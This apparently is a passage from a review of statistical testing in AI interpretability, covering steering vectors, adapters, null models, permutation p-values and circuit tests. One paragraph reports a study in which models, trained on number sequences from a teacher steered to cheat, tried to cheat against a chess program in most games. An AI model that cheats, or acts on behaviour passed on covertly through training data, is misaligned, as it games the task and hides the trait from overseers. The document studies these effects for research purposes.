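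The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance in the outputs that each method explained. $R^2$ is negative when a method's predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Test inputs | Steering vector | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| New integers from the same range | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| The same integers plus 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| The same integers written as English words | −0.13 | 0.16 |

The vector did better on new integers than the best linear formula, which scored 0.27, so it had captured part of the network's non-linear behaviour. But the language model had no prior representation of this network for the vector to activate, so training must have made the language model's existing computations approximate the network's outputs. Success on new examples of the same kind therefore does not show that a model already represented the target.

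The vector and the adapter had looked equally good until the inputs were changed. Adding 0.5 to the inputs brought the vector's score below the linear formula's original score, and writing them as words made the vector do worse than guessing the average. Some of the drop from adding 0.5 may come from the unfamiliar decimal notation rather than from a poorly learned function, but the adapter's score fell much less with the same notation.

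Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models counted how often a letter occurs in a list of words. A trained vector raised accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent for counts from 0 to 10. For counts from 11 to 15, which did not occur in training, accuracy was zero with the vector and 11.1 per cent with the best adapter trained by subliminal learning.

Performance outside the training distribution is thus better evidence than the training score or the uniqueness of the vector, but only if the new test would expose the suspected shortcut. Qwen2.5-Math trained with random rewards still improved on problems outside its reinforcement learning data, because its habits helped on those problems too. Parasite features likewise carried over to new words. Asking a model to name a city after training it only on distances is a stricter test, since a vector that only made certain numbers more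 likely would fail.

### An adapter trained on unrelated answers

The letter-counting experiment also includes one of the clearest controls for adapters. Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned a teacher on 39,600 counting examples, which raised its accuracy to 97.6 per cent. They then had the teacher answer general instructions, removed anything related to counting letters or spelling, and kept 11,000 prompts with their answers. A new adapter trained on these raised the original model's counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, averaged over three training runs.

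Training on any model-written answers might have raised accuracy, for instance by making the model follow instructions more closely. The control was another adapter trained on the same 11,000 prompts with the same settings and random seed, but with answers from the original model. Its accuracy was 26.6 per cent, slightly below the accuracy before training. The first adapter's gain must have come from something in the teacher's answers, unlike the gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math, which needed no information about the task.

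The effect also depended on the network. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control and 9.8 per cent without training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on counting examples raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

The control answers came from a model with no fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show which part of the teacher's fine-tuning mattered. The teacher had learned both to count letters and to reply with a single plausible number. A teacher trained on the same examples with shuffled counts would have learned only the style of reply. Training an adapter on that teacher's answers would show how much of the gain comes from the style of reply.

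Their chess experiment used a control of this kind. They steered a teacher to cheat against a chess program and trained adapters on number sequences the teacher wrote. The trained models tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. With random vectors of the same strength, the rate was at most 7.3 per cent, so the effect depended on which vector steered the teacher.

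## Turning a control into a statistical test

Most of the controls so far compare two numbers. A statistical test also accounts for how much the control's score varies from run to run, which determines whether the gap between the numbers could be luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number.

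The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit null models. A null model, such as a randomised network, is a version of the network or the procedure that lacks what the researchers claim to have found.

### Probing a BERT with random weights

The paper's control is the language model BERT with all its weights randomised. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components correlated with the sentiment of the review at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations were weak and would not be significant after an ordinary correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, and probably comes from traces of words such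 as "awful" that remain in the averaged activations.

They then compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised versions. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. In a third task, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The randomised versions kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant by the final layers.

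A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Much of what a probe needs to recognise parts of speech is already in the embeddings and is still present after they pass through random layers. Comparing against random layers therefore measures what the trained layers add, while comparing against random guessing also counts information that was already in the input.

### The procedure

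For a steering vector, the test has four steps:

1. Choose the statistic in advance, for example the number of percentage points by which steering raises the rate of honest answers on test prompts.
2. Choose a null that fits the claim, and run the whole pipeline on $B$ null versions. The pipeline includes computing the vector, scaling it, searching for a layer and strength, and scoring the answers.
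3. Count the null versions that score at least as high as the real one. Call this number $b$.
4. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the real vector raises honesty by 12 points, and the experimenter builds 99 more vectors from shuffled labels. If two of them raise it by 12 points or more, $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03. With five shuffled vectors, $p$ cannot fall below 1/6, or 0.17, even if the real vector beats all five. The experimenter needs at least 19 shuffled vectors to reach a $p$ of 0.05.

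Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1. If the real run is no different from the null runs, it is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top $b+1$ is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. An experimenter who used $b/B$ with 20 nulls would declare success at the 5 per cent level whenever $b$ was 0 or 1. That happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5 per cent. Running many tests produces more of these false positives. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a $p$ of exactly zero by chance.

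Testing several layers or several kinds of null also requires more runs. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, so no layer could pass, however good its probe. At least 239 networks are needed before a layer can pass. Luo and colleagues had this problem in an audit with three kinds of null and a threshold of 0.01. The smallest corrected $p$ their first 100 draws could give was about 0.03, so they increased the number of draws to 320.

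### Many prompts do not replace many nulls

A single control vector can produce a tiny $p$ when it is tested on many prompts. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, for example, the random direction shifted behaviour at the highest strength with a $p$ of 0.0036 over 100 matched story seeds. The shift would probably recur on new stories, even though the direction has no intended meaning. Only testing more random directions can show how unusual a learned vector's effect is.

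Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured how often a similar mistake produces false positives in simulated health studies, where each participant contributes many records. Treating the records as independent gave a false positive in 70 to 80 per cent of simulations with no real effect. Shuffling labels between participants and repeating the analysis lowered the rate to between 2.5 and 10 per cent.

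### Tuning every null afresh

Experimenters usually try more than one layer and strength. Suppose that random vectors change a score by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that an experimenter tries 8 layers and 5 strengths and keeps the best result. If the 40 results were independent, the best result for a meaningless vector would average about 8.6 points. Random vectors tested at one fixed setting exceed 6.6 points only 5 per cent of the time, but the tuned, meaningless vector would exceed that threshold 87 per cent of the time. If each random vector is also scored at the best of its 40 settings, the threshold rises to about 12 points and the advantage from tuning disappears. In practice, neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the real bias is smaller.

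In Alve's simulations with eight candidate pipelines and no real effect, shuffling the labels only after choosing the best pipeline gave false positives in six of 25 studies (24 per cent). Choosing the best pipeline again after each shuffle reduced this to one of 25 (4 per cent). These rates are rough because they come from so few studies.

Tuning on separate data solves only part of the problem. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, chose each vector's strength on one half of the questions and tested it largely on the other half, which keeps the strength from being fitted to particular questions. However, it chose the strength at which the vector differed most from the average of ten random vectors, and it did not tune the random vectors separately. If a random vector reliably works better at some other strength, it will do so on new questions too. Raj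 likewise chose the layer where the learned vector worked best and tested the controls there. Both designs can show that a learned vector beats random ones at one chosen setting, but not that it would still beat them if each were tested at its own best setting.

When a search covers many parts of a network, researchers can build the null distribution from the best score in each search of shuffled data. Robbani (*Readable, Faithful, Used*, 2026) looked for attention heads in Mistral-7B in which the distances between demographic groups match the differences in their survey answers. After each shuffle of the groups, Robbani recomputed the correlation for all 1,024 heads and kept the highest. The cutoff for the top 5 per cent of shuffles was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the groups unshuffled, the best head exceeded the cutoff for all six types.

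A significant result can still be exaggerated. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and measured it on another, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32.

Repeating a search takes little compute for probes, because the experimenter can reuse stored activations. It takes much more for adapters and reinforcement learning, where each null requires another training run. If the experimenter has enough compute for only 19 null runs, the p-value can reach 0.05 only if the real run beats all of them.

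### Effect size

The value of $p$ depends on how many nulls reach the real score, and barely reflects how far the score exceeds them. In the place-name task, the improvement was modest, but it put the trained network's final layers about 25 standard deviations above the random networks because those networks differed very little from one another. With few nulls, $p$ can also stay high when the difference is large. Nguyen and colleagues used five random vectors in their negation experiments, so a ranking could not have given a $p$ below 0.17, even though the median rate of added negations with those vectors was zero.

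A useful report therefore gives the real score, the typical null score and the upper end of the null scores alongside $p$. In Luo and colleagues' audit, a vector against sycophancy changed the preference for the truthful answer by 4.23 logits, more than any of 320 random directions did, though 5 per cent of those directions changed it by more than 2.35 logits, over half as much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a minimum effect size in advance and uses the permutation test only as supporting evidence where few rearrangements of the data are possible.

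### Which null fits which claim

| Null | Claim it can test | Too easy to beat if | Too hard to beat if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The direction matters, beyond the size of the push | The model barely responds to most random directions | Most of the learned vector's length lies on an inert coordinate |
| Random target | The score depends on the target, beyond what the training procedure can produce | The arbitrary task is harder to learn than the real one | The shuffled labels preserve much of the real contrast |
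| Other target | The effect is specific to this target | The other target differs in incidental ways, such as its answer words | The two targets share a real concept |
| Randomised weights | The result depends on what the network learned | Randomisation also destroys ordinary properties, such as the scale of activations | The input already contains the answer |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The result depends on later training | The checkpoint comes from the very start of training | The network had already learned the target |

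The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. Arbitrary labels did this for DAS in CausalGym, and a covariance-matched baseline did it for the errors of sparse autoencoders. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both kinds of null, shuffled labels and covariance-matched directions, and applies the same estimation and intervention procedure to them as to the real vector.

Some nulls are useless for a particular statistic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among its nulls. A rotation would not change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate in the same way, so even a perfect probe would fail a test against this null.

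Luo and colleagues tested a vector that was the average of 128 differences between paired activations. To make one kind of null vector, they reversed the sign of each difference with a probability of one half before averaging, then scaled the result to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector did. Four of 320 such vectors matched or beat the real one, giving a corrected $p$ of 0.016, which missed the threshold of 0.01. All four were close copies of the real vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 to it.

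Suppose, as an extreme example, that every difference points along the same direction $u$. Then any choice of signs gives a multiple of $u$, and after rescaling, about half of the nulls are identical to the real vector, so $p$ is about 0.5 however well the vector works. Before rescaling, a typical null is only about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 9 per cent, of the real vector's length. Leaving the nulls at their natural length would avoid the problem, but the comparison would then mix the effect of direction with that of length.

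The formula for $p$ also assumes that, if the claim is false, the real run is another draw from the null distribution. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this makes the test exact. Shuffled labels come close to meeting the assumption, because a meaningless labelling is interchangeable with any shuffle of it. Random directions don't meet it, because even a meaningless difference in means tends to change the output more than they do, so its effect can exceed theirs far more often than $p$ suggests. With randomised weights, $p$ only ranks the trained network among random ones, because the trained weights are already known not to be random.

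### An earlier test for circuits

The closest precursor is the set of tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024). A circuit is a small part of a model's network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is thought to perform one task. The researchers ran each circuit with the connections outside it either switched off or carrying activations from an altered input, and checked how closely its performance matched the full model's.

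One test compares the circuit with 100 random circuits, and it gets harder to pass as the random circuits get larger. Two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for completing sentences with the right name and one for predicting a later year, were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller models beat random circuits only when the random circuits contained no more than about 30 per cent of the connections.

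Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal one, which performs as well as the full model, leaves nothing relevant to the task in the rest of the model, and has no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into artificial models met all three criteria. Of the four discovered circuits, one met two criteria, another met one, and the two in GPT-2 small met none. Removing about half the connections from the circuit for the task involving years did not make it less faithful.

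A circuit passes these strict tests when the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis that it is ideal, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often two of the tests miss a faulty circuit. They also found a problem with one of their statistics that using more random circuits would not fix. For both circuits in GPT-2 small, one way of replacing activations made removing the circuit look more damaging than removing everything.

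### Problems that a null does not remove

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a method allows only one direction for something the network stores in a more complicated way.
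- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a probe shows that activations contain a concept, for example, and the researchers conclude that the network uses it.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

Repeated runs and corrections deal with estimation error, and well-chosen nulls reveal many mismatches. Non-identifiability, where different explanations fit equally well, remains even with unlimited data and a perfect null. The paper's example is a network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one with only $B$. Both would outperform circuits from random networks that cannot copy their input, and both would get the same low $p$-value. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are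 the same size.

An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 in the same way rules out the explanation with only $A$, which leaves the circuit that contains both units. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

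Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Larger networks had more explanations. Training one network on several tasks left fewer explanations, but still more than one. These are toy networks, and some of the explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm, but no one has shown that the problem disappears in larger models.

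Steering vectors have the same ambiguity. To a first approximation, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. In two language models, they added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits. The measured trait differed by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible.

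They also compared vectors built by two different methods. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. That similarity alone doesn't show that both vectors work, because two vectors that hardly change the output would also have similar effects. Comparing each with no steering would rule that out. The eight perpendicular sets of vectors that Cai and colleagues trained are a better example of different directions affecting the same behaviour, since each set improved the model's reasoning. A low $p$ can therefore support the claim that a direction affects a behaviour, but not that it is the only direction that does.

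### Objections to the statistical approach

Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without a general statistical framework. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and probes with limited capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. That is a fair reply for estimation error, but when several explanations fit, the main remedy is a better method, namely better interventions.

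A more practical objection is that an intervention only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues accept that several incompatible explanations may be harmless if each one lets people predict and control the network well enough. A steering vector's mechanism may matter little to an engineer who will use the vector only on the kind of prompt it was tested on. The mechanism matters more when someone infers from the vector how the model works, or expects the vector to have the same effect on unfamiliar prompts.

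Formal requirements may also be premature. *Position* (2026) discusses this view as an alternative to its own, which is that papers making causal claims should disclose the assumptions behind them. None of the ten papers it audited had a section devoted to such assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

That exemption makes the boundary between exploring and testing important. Alve notes that repeating the analysis on every null cannot correct for choices the researcher made earlier, after seeing previous results. Correcting for those requires a preregistered plan or new data. Watching the results and stopping at a favourable moment causes a related error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this error with a method that stays valid under continuous monitoring. Applying it to circuits in GPT-2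 small and to small image classifiers showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.
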